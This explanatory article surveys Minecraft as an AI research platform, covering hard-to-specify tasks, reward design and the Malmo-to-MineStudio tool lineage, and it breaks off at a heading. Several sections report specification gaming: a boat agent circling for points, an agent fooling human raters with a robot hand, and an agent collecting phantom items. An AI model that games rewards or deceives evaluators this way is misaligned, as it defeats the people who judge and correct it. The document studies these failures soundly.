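# Minecraft as a research platform for open-ended and hard-to-specify tasks, from Project Malmo to MineDojo

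## What happens in Minecraft, and what makes a task hard to specify?

Minecraft is a sandbox video game that the Swedish company Mojang Studios released in full in 2011. It has sold more than 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Since at least 2015, artificial intelligence researchers have written programs that play it and studied how those programs learn. Some of this work concerns goals that take thousands of correct actions to reach. Other work concerns goals that any player would recognise but nobody can write down as a formula, such as building a house that suits its village. People often confuse the two problems, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the game.

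### Blocks, tools and a dragon

The player sees a landscape of cubes through a character's eyes. Each cube is a block of some material, such as dirt, stone, wood or ore, and the player can break nearly any block, carry it away and place it elsewhere. The game generates the landscape from a number called a seed, so a new seed gives new plains, forests, caves and villages. The landscape extends further than anyone is likely to walk.

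In survival mode, the standard way to play, the character starts with no items and has a health bar and a hunger bar. Monsters appear in dark places and at night, and a full day lasts only twenty minutes, so most players build a shelter early on. A character that dies drops everything it was carrying and starts again from its spawn point. Beyond survival, nothing is compulsory. The game lists optional achievements, but players can ignore them and spend a month building a cathedral instead.

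Most items require other items first, and this order is called the technology tree. Players hit a tree until it yields a log. They turn logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, a block that allows larger recipes. At the table they combine planks and sticks into a wooden pickaxe, which they use to mine cobblestone. They use the cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. They mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelt it into ingots in the furnace, and combine the ingots with sticks to make an iron pickaxe, which they need to mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two more sticks make a diamond pickaxe.

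Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed paid players on this route for *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project that trained a program on videos of people playing. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. Fewer than half got a diamond pickaxe within the 20-minute limit. The game runs in ticks of one twentieth of a second, so a program that uses the same keyboard and mouse controls makes 24,000 choices in those 20 minutes.

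The nearest thing Minecraft has to an ending is killing the Ender Dragon. To reach it, players build a portal to the Nether, an underworld of lava, and kill creatures called blazes for their rods. They also need pearls from endermen, which can teleport. They combine the rods and pearls into eyes of ender, which fly towards a buried stronghold when thrown. A second portal in the stronghold leads to the dragon. After killing it, the player can reach the closing credits, then return to the world and keep playing indefinitely. Speedrunners have finished in under seven minutes. Killing the dragon takes much more fighting and searching than getting a diamond, and the player has to survive in two more dimensions, but it is just as clear whether the player has succeeded.

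### How a program learns to play

An agent is a program that observes the game and chooses actions. Baker and colleagues' agent received a small picture of the screen at every tick and chose keypresses and mouse movements. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. The policy π gives each possible action aₜ at tick t a probability π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far. If a tree trunk is straight ahead and the agent has no wood in its inventory, a good policy gives nearly all the probability to holding down the attack button.

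A reward function is a formula or program that gives the agent a number for what it does. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) contains a typical one for the iron pickaxe. It lists twelve events and gives each a value: 1 point for a log, 20 for a stone pickaxe, 30 for the iron pickaxe itself. Each event also has a cap on how often it counts. If event e has value rₑ and cap cₑ, and happens nₑ times, the total reward is

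R = Σₑ rₑ · min(nₑ, cₑ)

and the maximum is 140. The caps do real work. Without them, 31 logs would be worth more than the iron pickaxe, and an agent could do very well by felling trees all day.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to reward more probable. An agent that happens to hit a trunk for long enough gets a log and a reward, and afterwards hits trunks more often. But the agent has to get that first log by chance, which is very unlikely. Baker and colleagues note that a log takes 60 consecutive ticks of attacking, even for an agent already facing the tree. If an untrained policy attacks with probability one half at each tick, the probability of attacking for all 60 is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Their agent that started from a random network never learned to collect logs reliably.

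This is why researchers are interested in human demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton et al., 2019) presents a dataset in which each recording holds, for every tick, the image on the player's screen, the inventory and other facts about the game, and the player's key presses and mouse movements. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action the human took in each situation, by adjusting the network to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over the recorded actions. It uses no reward. People facing trees hold down the attack button, so the cloned policy does too. The policy can also copy unhelpful behaviour to excess. Human players do nothing on 35% of ticks, but early versions of the OpenAI agent often did nothing on more than 95%, until the team cut idle stretches out of the data.

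Demonstrations are one kind of human feedback. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) uses "learning from human feedback" to mean training on any information people give about what they want, instead of relying on a hand-written reward function. For example, a person might watch two videos of agents building a house and say which did better. With enough of these comparisons, researchers can train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find a piece of behaviour, and then use its predictions as the reward.

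### Sparse, open-ended and hard to specify

Obtaining a diamond is hard, but the task is easy to specify because a program can check the inventory for one. Guss and colleagues set this task, with one point for the diamond and nothing before it. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions, and an agent that never completes the sequence can't learn from it which actions were useful. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a standard reinforcement learning agent made negligible progress in a Minecraft-like game when it was rewarded only for finding a diamond. The same algorithm consistently learned the whole sequence once it also received AI-generated rewards for intermediate steps. The organisers of the first MineRL diamond competition also rewarded the prerequisites, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL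 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Even then, there can be long gaps between rewards, since people often need more than 10,000 actions to get from an iron pickaxe to a diamond.

"Open-ended" describes the world rather than any one task in it. An open-ended world sets no single goal and allows an unlimited range of them. Guss and colleagues count 371 distinct items in Minecraft's hierarchy and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to collect them all, not counting everything people build, farm or fight. This breadth is difficult for an agent because it must be given a goal or choose one, and skill at breeding sheep may not help it smelt iron. Yet checking whether it has collected any one of the 371 items is as easy as checking for the diamond, so a world could be open-ended without containing any task that is hard to specify.

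A task is hard to specify when people can describe it and judge the result but nobody can write an adequate reward function for it. One task in the BASALT competition is to build a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging the village. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they chose tasks around "high-level concepts that cannot be easily identified programmatically". "House", "style" and "damage" are all such concepts. A hard-to-specify task can still be short and easy for a person. Baker and colleagues' paid players already knew what a house was, so the instruction to build a basic one in ten minutes took one sentence and named little besides the permitted materials and tools.

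### An attempt at a reward for the house

Suppose a programmer tries anyway. No training run is needed to see what goes wrong, only some malice.

A reward for building a house in a village is hard to specify. If an agent earns one point for each block it places, it can score by placing and breaking the same block until time runs out. Counting only the blocks still standing at the end prevents this, but a long wall or a layer of dirt over the village square can then score as well as a house.

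The next version gives ten points for a door and ten for a roof. The program needs a test for a roof, so suppose it counts any block the agent has placed with air underneath. Most Minecraft blocks stay in place when their support is removed, so a door in an open field with a single plank floating beside it earns full marks. The programmer then requires the door to lead into a closed room at least three blocks long, three wide and two high. This rules out the plank, but a hole in a hillside with a door on the front still passes, and so does any house that was already in the village. Checking that the agent placed the walls itself would exclude both, but a windowless dirt box would still pass.

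Matching the village's style is even harder to specify. The program could list the materials in the existing houses and reward the agent for using them in the same proportions. The agent can then replace its dirt box with a box of the correct wood and stone, with the right number of window panes laid in the floor. The easiest place to get those materials is the walls of the existing houses, so the programmer subtracts points for every village block that the agent breaks. The agent can still brick up a villager's front door, because that doesn't break any blocks. If the penalty covers every change to the village, the agent also loses points for building the new house.

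A patient programmer could go on like this, and the boxes would gradually look more like houses. Programs can detect houses to some extent, since Guss and colleagues list building a "house-like structure" among the events marked automatically in their recordings. But the people in those recordings were playing the game, and the marker had no influence on what they did. If it were used as a reward, training would push the agent towards whatever sets the marker off.

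The same thing happens with objects far simpler than houses. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, and they remark that it is easy to miss one such condition.

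*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason not to expect a final patch. It defines a proxy reward as "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that when every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. In all other cases, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A given training run may not find such a change, though, and plenty of imperfect rewards work well enough in practice.

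### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The standard example is a boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People playing the game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

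The goal in CoastRunners is easy to define, since a program can tell whether a boat has crossed the line. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way* that designers use proxies for two separate reasons. The true goal may be too sparse to train on, or too difficult to state precisely. They also describe a Minecraft case of the sparse kind, from the OpenAI project. A player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment sees the item appear without having made it. This phantom item is useless, but the reward function counted it. One version of the agent learned to collect rewards for tools it did not have, which interfered with learning to make them. This mistake can be fixed cleanly because the game records whether a crafting event took place, but it has no such record for the village house.

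More capable systems still game their measures, a behaviour also commonly called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that newer models do this in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

For the house, the natural alternative is to let people judge. Krakovna and colleagues point out that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it, which is true of houses. But agents can fool judges too. In one experiment they describe, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and rated how well it grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

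## Why study hard-to-specify goals in a sandbox game?

If human judgment is to replace the reward function, researchers need a way to check that an agent has learned from people. They usually take a game or simulation that already has a score, hide the score, train the agent on demonstrations or comparisons, and then count its points. Shah and colleagues, in their 2021 proposal for the BASALT competition, object that an agent can do well on this test while learning very little from people, because the environment itself reveals the goal. This is the strongest argument for moving to Minecraft, and it rests on two experiments that didn't involve Minecraft.

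### High scores without a reward

The first experiment used games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s whose games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 of these games and six other environments without ever rewarding them for points. The agents' only reward was for being surprised. One network φ turns each observation x into a short summary, and another network f tries to predict the next summary from the current observation and the agent's action a. The reward at step t is the prediction error:

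rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

A curious agent stops earning reward from anything it has seen often, because it can predict it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, this reward was enough to produce good play. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while running out of lives brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. Across the Atari games, the better of two main versions of the curious agent outscored a random agent 75% of the time.

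Shah and colleagues attribute such results to how Atari games treat failure. An agent that doesn't take the winning actions gets stuck or dies, which ends the episode (one run of the game). The experiment suggests that the problem goes further. Burda and colleagues had already removed the signal that tells an agent its episode is over, because an agent rewarded only with one point for every step it stays alive can reach a high score in Breakout. Their agents still avoided dying, since death sent them back to an opening they could predict. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that looks for novelty often makes progress in the game too.

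Beating a random player takes little skill, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. The proposal's claim that these agents tend to get high reward is therefore a little generous. The objection still holds, though, because if an agent can earn a good part of the score without any human feedback, the score is a poor measure of what another agent learned from feedback.

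The second experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, were studying generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. If D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that action a in situation s came from the expert, the agent's reward is

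r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

so the agent earns more when the discriminator mistakes it for the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues then left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5. Every action now earned −log(0.5) = log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the robot did. An agent that lasted T steps collected T · log 2 in total, and the only way to collect more was to last longer.

Hopper ends the episode when the robot falls, so this reward taught the agent to stay up. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000 points on Hopper's real reward function, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which had demonstrations to copy. The real reward includes a bonus for every step the robot survives, and Rohin Shah, the lead organiser of BASALT, describes the 1,000-point policy in a newsletter summary as one that stands still. A person judging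 whether the robot was hopping forward would give it less than a third of the marks.

The same reward does harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried it on a robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and the agent completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 demonstrations. Because each extra step earned some reward, the agent could earn more by staying near the expert's path than by finishing. A good score on Hopper may therefore show only that the reward happened to be positive in a task where lasting longer is good.

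In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect in a world with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Two published implementations of GAIL matched the expert when the reward was +1 per step, but did worse than random when it was −1. Another implementation of the same method did well with −1 and badly with +1. These differences came from how the programmers had coded the method, but on Hopper they could easily be mistaken for differences in the ability to imitate.

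### Can researchers repair the old benchmarks?

Researchers can partly prevent standard benchmarks from giving away the task, and some had done so before BASALT. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) noted that the conditions for ending an episode "encode information about the task". It stopped ending episodes when a simulated robot fell over and instead used a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. It also ran each Atari game as one continuous episode and covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle, in case the agent learned to read it. Later, *imitation* (2022), a library of imitation-learning code, used versions of Hopper and two other simulated walkers in which the episode continues after a fall. Kostrikov and colleagues left the environment unchanged and had their algorithm learn a reward for the state after the ending, so that the agent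 no longer treated every ending as worth zero.

These repairs change how episodes end and, in the Atari games, hide the score. They don't give the agent more goals to choose between, and Minecraft's range of possible goals is the stronger part of the argument for using it. In Pong, as Shah points out, you either hit the ball back or you die. An agent that had to guess what people wanted in Pong would guess correctly without asking, even with the score covered.

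A player in a Minecraft village could be trying to build a house, pen some animals, find a cave or make a waterfall. The player can stay alive while doing any of these, so we can infer very little from survival about which one someone wants.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps to build a house whose plan only its partner can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant has to work out what its partner wants before it can score well. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm easily built houses when it knew the plan, but when it didn't, the basic version contributed nothing. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to place hardly any. A new algorithm, which predicts the plan from what its partner does, built 27% of the house and cut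 the partner's actions from 200 to 158. The partner in these runs was a program trained to imitate people, but the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took.

### Does Minecraft have goals of its own?

Minecraft has some built-in goals, including survival, the optional achievements and the technology tree. Burda and colleagues mention playing it as something people do without any external reward. But if they are right that game designers lay out a path for curious players, Minecraft's designers did so too. An agent that looked for unfamiliar items would have good reason to climb the technology tree, and might make an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, without being asked. Obtaining a diamond is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can learn what people want, although it remains a good test of learning from sparse rewards.

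Minecraft's built-in goals matter less when a task lies outside the game's usual progression. For example, collecting better tools doesn't bring an agent much closer to taking a scenic photograph of a waterfall, one of the BASALT tasks. Creative mode also removes most of the pressure to survive and craft, because it makes the character invulnerable and supplies every material.

However, the BASALT organisers reveal some information about the tasks through the starting conditions. On the waterfall task, the agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water and a snowball, which it throws to mark the moment of the photograph. On the animal pen task, it starts in a village with building materials and the right food for luring animals. Someone given these items could guess roughly what to do, but not that the photograph should be scenic or that the pen should stand next to a house, and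 judges care about such details. So Minecraft reveals less about the intended task than Hopper does, but it still reveals some of it. One could measure how much by asking judges to rate a curious agent with the same starting items and no feedback. The proposal relies on the Atari and Hopper results instead.

Players may also ask mostly for a tiny fraction of what the game allows. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) expect this in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, a research plan from Facebook, and welcome it because an assistant that handles the common requests is already useful. But it makes goal learning harder to test, since an agent that always builds a small wooden house would sometimes be right by luck.

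### Other attractions, and what they cost

Researchers had other reasons for choosing Minecraft well before 2021. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues wanted agents that could learn many different tasks, and were drawn to the game's "infinitely varied game-play" (*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*). Their platform, which Microsoft released to the public in 2016, also let different groups compare results in the same world. Szlam and colleagues add that players and agents share concepts. A player can ask for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top, and anyone watching can see whether the agent has built one.

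Many people also know Minecraft well. Szlam and colleagues cite 91 million monthly players in October 2018. Shah notes that researchers can easily hire experts to give feedback and train agents on the many gameplay videos on YouTube. A chess expert could also judge an agent's play, but would mostly confirm what the result of the game already showed.

The agent sees the world through its character's eyes and has to walk to things and look at them, as a robot would. How close this comes to reality is debatable. Linn (2016), in *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*, quotes José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who tried Malmo early, as saying that Minecraft is "very close to the real world in many ways". Szlam and colleagues concede that it looks much less realistic than simulators of house interiors and has a coarse grid, simple physics and few recipes. Some of its rules are also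 odd. One bucket of water is enough for a large waterfall, and a player with two buckets can produce unlimited water. An agent that masters the waterfall task has learned some facts that are true only in Minecraft, which is one reason to be careful about what carries over to the real world.

These simplifications can also be useful, but the two research programmes disagree about whether to rely on them. A program with access to Minecraft's internal state can find a path or build a wall by following a script. Szlam and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because it leaves them free to study how to understand what the player wants. Shah and colleagues forbid contestants from extracting such information, even during training, because they argue that real-world applications rarely come with a perfect simulator. Their rule makes the test more realistic, but agents then have to learn to see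 and move before anyone can test whether they understand the task.

Mistakes in the game hurt nobody. In the BBC's *Minecraft to run artificial intelligence experiments*, Katja Hofmann, who led the Malmo project, gave the example of putting lava in an agent's way to see how quickly it learns to deal with the danger. She saw the work as a step towards robotics in an environment "that we completely control and is very cheap to run". Researchers can modify the game to create almost any situation. Szlam and colleagues similarly note that a failed experiment with a commercial voice assistant can annoy customers and damage a brand, while a failure in a game may even be funny.

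Experiments in Minecraft are cheap compared with experiments on a robot, but not compared with those in simpler games. The 2017 preference-learning team trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps, which took about a day and cost about $25 in computing. One copy of Minecraft running at its normal 20 ticks per second would need 29 days to produce that many steps. Researchers can run several copies at once, and Malmo's public release included a way to run the game faster than normal, but drawing a three-dimensional world still takes more computation than drawing Pong. Shah and colleagues suggested a rough limit of $100 of computing and five hours of human feedback per task, partly so that the largest network wouldn't simply win. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the world to a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks so that university laboratories could afford to train agents in it. Crafter, a two-dimensional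 game with a similar technology tree, also reduces the computation needed.

A rich world also makes failures harder to explain. Shah and colleagues trained a behavioural cloning agent on the waterfall task as a baseline, and it learned to go near waterfalls but usually didn't make one. They presume that this is because people place water in only a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, but someone watching the agent can't tell whether it has missed the point of the task or just never learned to use the bucket. Freire and colleagues argue that complex benchmarks are slow and can't isolate such failures, whereas each of their miniature worlds tests one ability. They propose using both kinds of benchmark, much as programmers test single functions as well as the whole program.

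## How did Project Malmo turn Minecraft into a laboratory?

Mojang made Minecraft for people, so the game has no reward function and no standard way for a learning algorithm to play it. Project Malmo connected the game to outside programs and gave researchers a file format for defining their own tasks and rewards. Katja Hofmann and her colleagues built it at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Several later platforms, including the one used in the MineRL competitions, were based on its code.

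### From search engines to a hill

Hofmann had the idea in about 2015, according to Microsoft's March 2016 announcement, *Project Malmo*. She was frustrated with research platforms that used simpler games. By then programs could do single things well, such as recognising words, but researchers could not combine these abilities the way an infant combines sight, sound and touch. In Minecraft, decisions had lasting consequences, researchers could make tasks harder as agents improved, and people and agents could share the same world.

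Her own field was search engines, which she wanted to make more like assistants. Millions of people depend on search to work predictably, so she couldn't easily test her theories on them.

Five computer scientists at Microsoft's New York laboratory worked on getting a Minecraft character to climb a hill without telling it to go uphill. The agent regularly fell into rivers and lava pits as it tried to work out, from small rewards along the way, that height mattered and daylight didn't.

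*Microsoft Is About to Turn 'Minecraft' Into a Petri Dish* (Peckham, 2016) described the platform under its first name, Project AIX. Only a small group of academics could use it until July 2016, when Microsoft open-sourced the code and Johnson and colleagues demonstrated it at a major AI conference. The public version also let agents converse with each other and with people. Linn reports that the team expected experienced researchers to use it and was pleasantly surprised by the interest from professors planning courses and children learning to program.

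### The game, the agent and the mission file

One part of Malmo is a mod for the Java edition of Minecraft, an add-on that changes how the game works. The other is a code library that researchers load into their own program. The agent runs in that program, so a researcher can replace the whole learning algorithm without changing the game. *Project Malmo* (2016), a conference demonstration, lists C++, Java, C#, Python and Lua among the languages the program can be written in.

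The two parts communicate through a mission, which is a text file in a format called XML. It defines the world, what the agent observes, which actions it may take, what earns reward and when the attempt ends. A run goes like this:

1. The researcher starts the modified game, which waits for a connection.
2. The outside program sends it the mission. The mod replies "MalmoOK", sets up the world and puts the character in it.
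3. The program asks for the current state of the world and receives the latest observations and rewards.
4. The agent's policy chooses an action, and the program sends it to the game as a command.
5. The character carries out the command, and the program goes back to step 3 until the mission ends.

In the first exercise of Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial*, the agent just stands in a field. But the same loop works however the agent chooses its actions. In *Talking-to-Build* (2025), the outside program monitors the game's chat, sends each player message to a language model, and turns the model's interpretation into commands for a character in creative mode.

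### Reaching a gold block

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to walk to a gold block ten steps away, past a pool of lava. The mission could look like this:

| Part of the mission | The researcher's choice |
|---|---|
| World | Flat ground, one gold block, a pool of lava three steps from the start |
| Observations | The character's position and the blocks around its feet |
| Actions | One step north, south, east or west |
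| Rewards | Still to decide |
| End | The character touches gold, dies in the lava, or has taken 200 steps |

Malmo has ready-made settings for most of this. The world can be flat, generated from a seed or loaded from a saved map. Microsoft warns in the documentation that forcing the game to reload the world is slow, but says that doing so guarantees that no changes, such as a hole in the ground or a bridge over the lava, carry over from one mission to the next. The observations in a sample mission by the programming blogger El Bruno (2017) include a grid of nearby blocks, whatever the character is looking at, and any creatures or objects within a set distance.

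Malmo also provides ready-made reward types, but the researcher has to choose which events affect the score and by how many points. Microsoft's *Mission Structure* lists rewards for touching a type of block, collecting or discarding an item, reaching a position, sending a command and ending the mission. For example, a researcher who wants to favor shorter routes might give 100 points for touching gold and subtract 1 point per step. A 10-step route would then earn 90 points, and a 30-step route would earn 70.

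The lava is now a problem because an agent that hasn't yet found the gold loses 200 points by wandering until the mission ends, but only 3 by walking straight into the lava. Trial and error will at first teach it to die quickly. A penalty of 100 for dying isn't enough, because −103 is still better than −200. The penalty has to be more than 197, or the mission has to be shorter. Freire and colleagues found the same preference for ending early in their three-state world when each step subtracted a point.

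Dancy, who teaches at Bucknell University, uses Malmo and lava to introduce students to Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it receives reward r, arrives in situation s′ and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best next action, γ sets how much future reward counts, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for the last step onto the gold starts at zero. The first time the agent takes that step, it earns 100 − 1 = 99 points and the mission ends, so the estimate rises to 9.9. On a later attempt, the estimate for the previous step also starts to rise. The value of the gold spreads back towards the start in this way, but only after the agent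 has found the gold by accident.

Custom missions in MineRL, a later platform, work similarly. MineRL's *Creating A Custom Environment* also uses a gold block, but starts the agent 90 blocks in the air with a diamond pickaxe and a bucket of water. Experienced players survive such falls by pouring out the water just before they land. The agent earns 50 points the first time it touches gold and another 50 when the mission ends. It earns nothing for using the bucket, so it has to discover that trick for itself.

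Malmo's ready-made rewards don't cover building tasks. Microsoft's *Goals of this Tutorial* explains that in Minecraft players' Build Battles, the winner is whoever builds the structure that best fits a theme. The tutorial adapts this for Malmo by dropping the theme and having researchers write a new reward for copying a given structure. Its final page, *Logging the initial similarity and finalizing the Reward Handler*, describes even the copying task as somewhat easy for people and much harder for the learning agents of its time. Malmo made it easy to try out a reward function, but it didn't help with tasks for which nobody could write one.

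### Competitions for several agents

In 2017, Microsoft used Malmo for a Collaborative AI Challenge in which agents could work together to catch a pig. Xiong, Chen and colleagues built the winning agent, HogRider (cited in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, 2025). Xech, a Microsoft employee, reports in *Project Malmo* that no approach was clearly better than the others and that many teams combined classic methods with newer ones.

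*The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) describes the next contest, which was more ambitious because it called for agents that could handle several games and unfamiliar partners and opponents. The organizers planned three games for the first edition, in 2018.

In Mob Chase, two or more agents share a small meadow with an animal. They earn 1 point each if they corner it, and an agent that leaves through an exit instead earns 0.2. The game is based on the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate. If a failed chase earns nothing, an agent should join in whenever the chance of success is above one in five. Most of the difficulty is in judging that chance, since it depends on what the other agents will do.

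Treasure Hunt takes place in a dungeon. Each team has collectors, who can pick up treasure, and fighters, who protect them. A team earns 0.25 points when its collector gets the treasure and another 0.5 when the collector reaches the exit, and the other teams lose the same amounts. If anyone on a team dies, every member loses 1 point, which is more than the 0.75 they can earn for complete success.

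Build Battle has two teams racing to build a given box-shaped structure. An agent earns 0.2 points for placing a correct block or removing a wrong one, and loses 0.2 for placing a wrong block or removing a correct one. If E is the number of correct blocks standing minus the number of wrong ones, the rewards over a whole game add up to

R = 0.2 · (E at the end − E at the start)

An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block, which was the first way to cheat the house reward. The fix is complete because the plan determines whether each block is correct.

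The organisers also tried to stop entrants from tailoring agents to particular versions of the games. In training, entrants could vary the weather, the types of block, the positions of creatures and the size of the playing area, but the final versions would stay secret until after the deadline. Teams would play each other in leagues covering all three games, and the top entries in each league would go through to the next round. An agent that was good at only one game was unlikely to get far. Perez-Liebana and colleagues wrote their paper as a plan for the contest, so it doesn't list entrants or report results.

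### MineRL, MineDojo and MineStudio

The 2019 MineRL competition asked for agents that could obtain a diamond, and its organisers built their software on Malmo. Milani and colleagues describe this software as a wrapper, code that puts a new interface around an existing program. The interface was Gym, an OpenAI standard that many reinforcement learning programs already used. A Gym program calls one function to start an attempt and another to take an action, which returns the next observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. Researchers could therefore connect an existing algorithm to Minecraft without learning Malmo's own commands. The MineRL team also fixed bugs in Malmo and made training faster, and several academic groups asked them for further extensions.

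MineRL still tailored the observations and actions to each task, which made it awkward to train one agent to do many things. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) built on MineRL's code and gave all tasks the same observations and actions. It also added support for the Nether and the End, the dragon's dimension, while MineRL natively supported only the ordinary world. New functions for setting the starting conditions helped the team define thousands of tasks.

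In *MineStudio*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2024) say that the MineRL and MineDojo simulators are still slow enough to hamper reinforcement learning. OpenAI's video project had extended MineRL and released some training code, but not the code for its reinforcement learning stage, so other groups found that stage hard to reproduce. MineStudio combines a faster simulator with OpenAI's recordings of players, several trained agents, and tools for training and testing new ones. Researchers customise the simulator with short pieces of code called callbacks, which can change the terrain, replace an observation or calculate a reward. They can write any program in a callback, so they are not limited to preset settings as they are with a mission file.

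Cai and colleagues also compare MineStudio with its rivals and find it better on nearly everything. They are a little unfair to MineDojo when they say it evaluates agents by "reward only", because Fan and colleagues had proposed a trained network for judging creative tasks. They have a more substantial complaint about Mineflayer, an open-source library, separate from the Malmo line, that lets programs control a Minecraft player and read the game's state as text. They argue that language-model agents relying on Mineflayer oversimplify the game, because human players have to look at a screen and use a keyboard and mouse.

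MineStudio has since become a common base for new work. *MCU* (2023), a benchmark that its developers later moved to MineStudio, uses callbacks to set up tasks and record the agent's play. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) uses a version of MineStudio that builds on MineRL, which makes it a distant descendant of Malmo. In November 2026, Xie, Hong and colleagues published *LiveCraft*, a 79-task benchmark that is also a distant descendant of Malmo. Training simulators usually wait for the agent to act. In LiveCraft's main setting, the game keeps running while a language model computes its next action, so a zombie can attack before the model responds. A separate program checks the agent's progress from the game's internal state, which the agent can't see.

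Not every new benchmark has switched. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's experience in one world helps it in another, and runs Minecraft 1.16.5 through MineRL. It resets the world and the inventory between the two, so that a leftover pickaxe can't be mistaken for learning. LiveCraft uses Minecraft 1.21.1, and Malmo runs on 1.11.2, from 2016. Mojang has since changed how the game generates terrain, so the same seed gives different landscapes in these versions. Malmo's early users had hoped that everyone would test agents in the same world, but ten years later most of them use Minecraft with worlds that often differ.

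### Is Malmo still maintained?

Malmo is still available, but active development appears to have stopped in late 2023. Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*, a catalogue page from June 2026, gives 12 October 2023 as the date of the last update to Microsoft's code and shows no contributions accepted in the previous 30 days. Ecosyste.ms, another catalogue, gives the date as 4 December 2023. In spring 2025 it listed 171 open issues, and Microsoft had not formally archived the code.

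Setting Malmo up now takes some patience. The instructions for one modified copy on GitHub require Java 8, released in 2014, because newer versions of Java can't build it. Some projects still use Malmo despite this, including *Talking-to-Build*. MOSAIC's *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)* describes a 2026 platform that offers 13 missions from the MARLÖ contest through a newer, Gym-style version of Malmo's interface. People can also play these missions with a keyboard and mouse.

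## What did the MineRL diamond competitions show about sparse rewards?

From 2019 to 2021, the MineRL team ran a yearly competition to train an agent that could get a diamond. No entrant in the main contest succeeded. In 2021 the organisers added a second track with hardly any restrictions, and its winner found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts. Comparing the two tracks shows which parts of a sparse-reward task are difficult for a learning agent, and how much help the organisers had already given.

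### The task and the recordings

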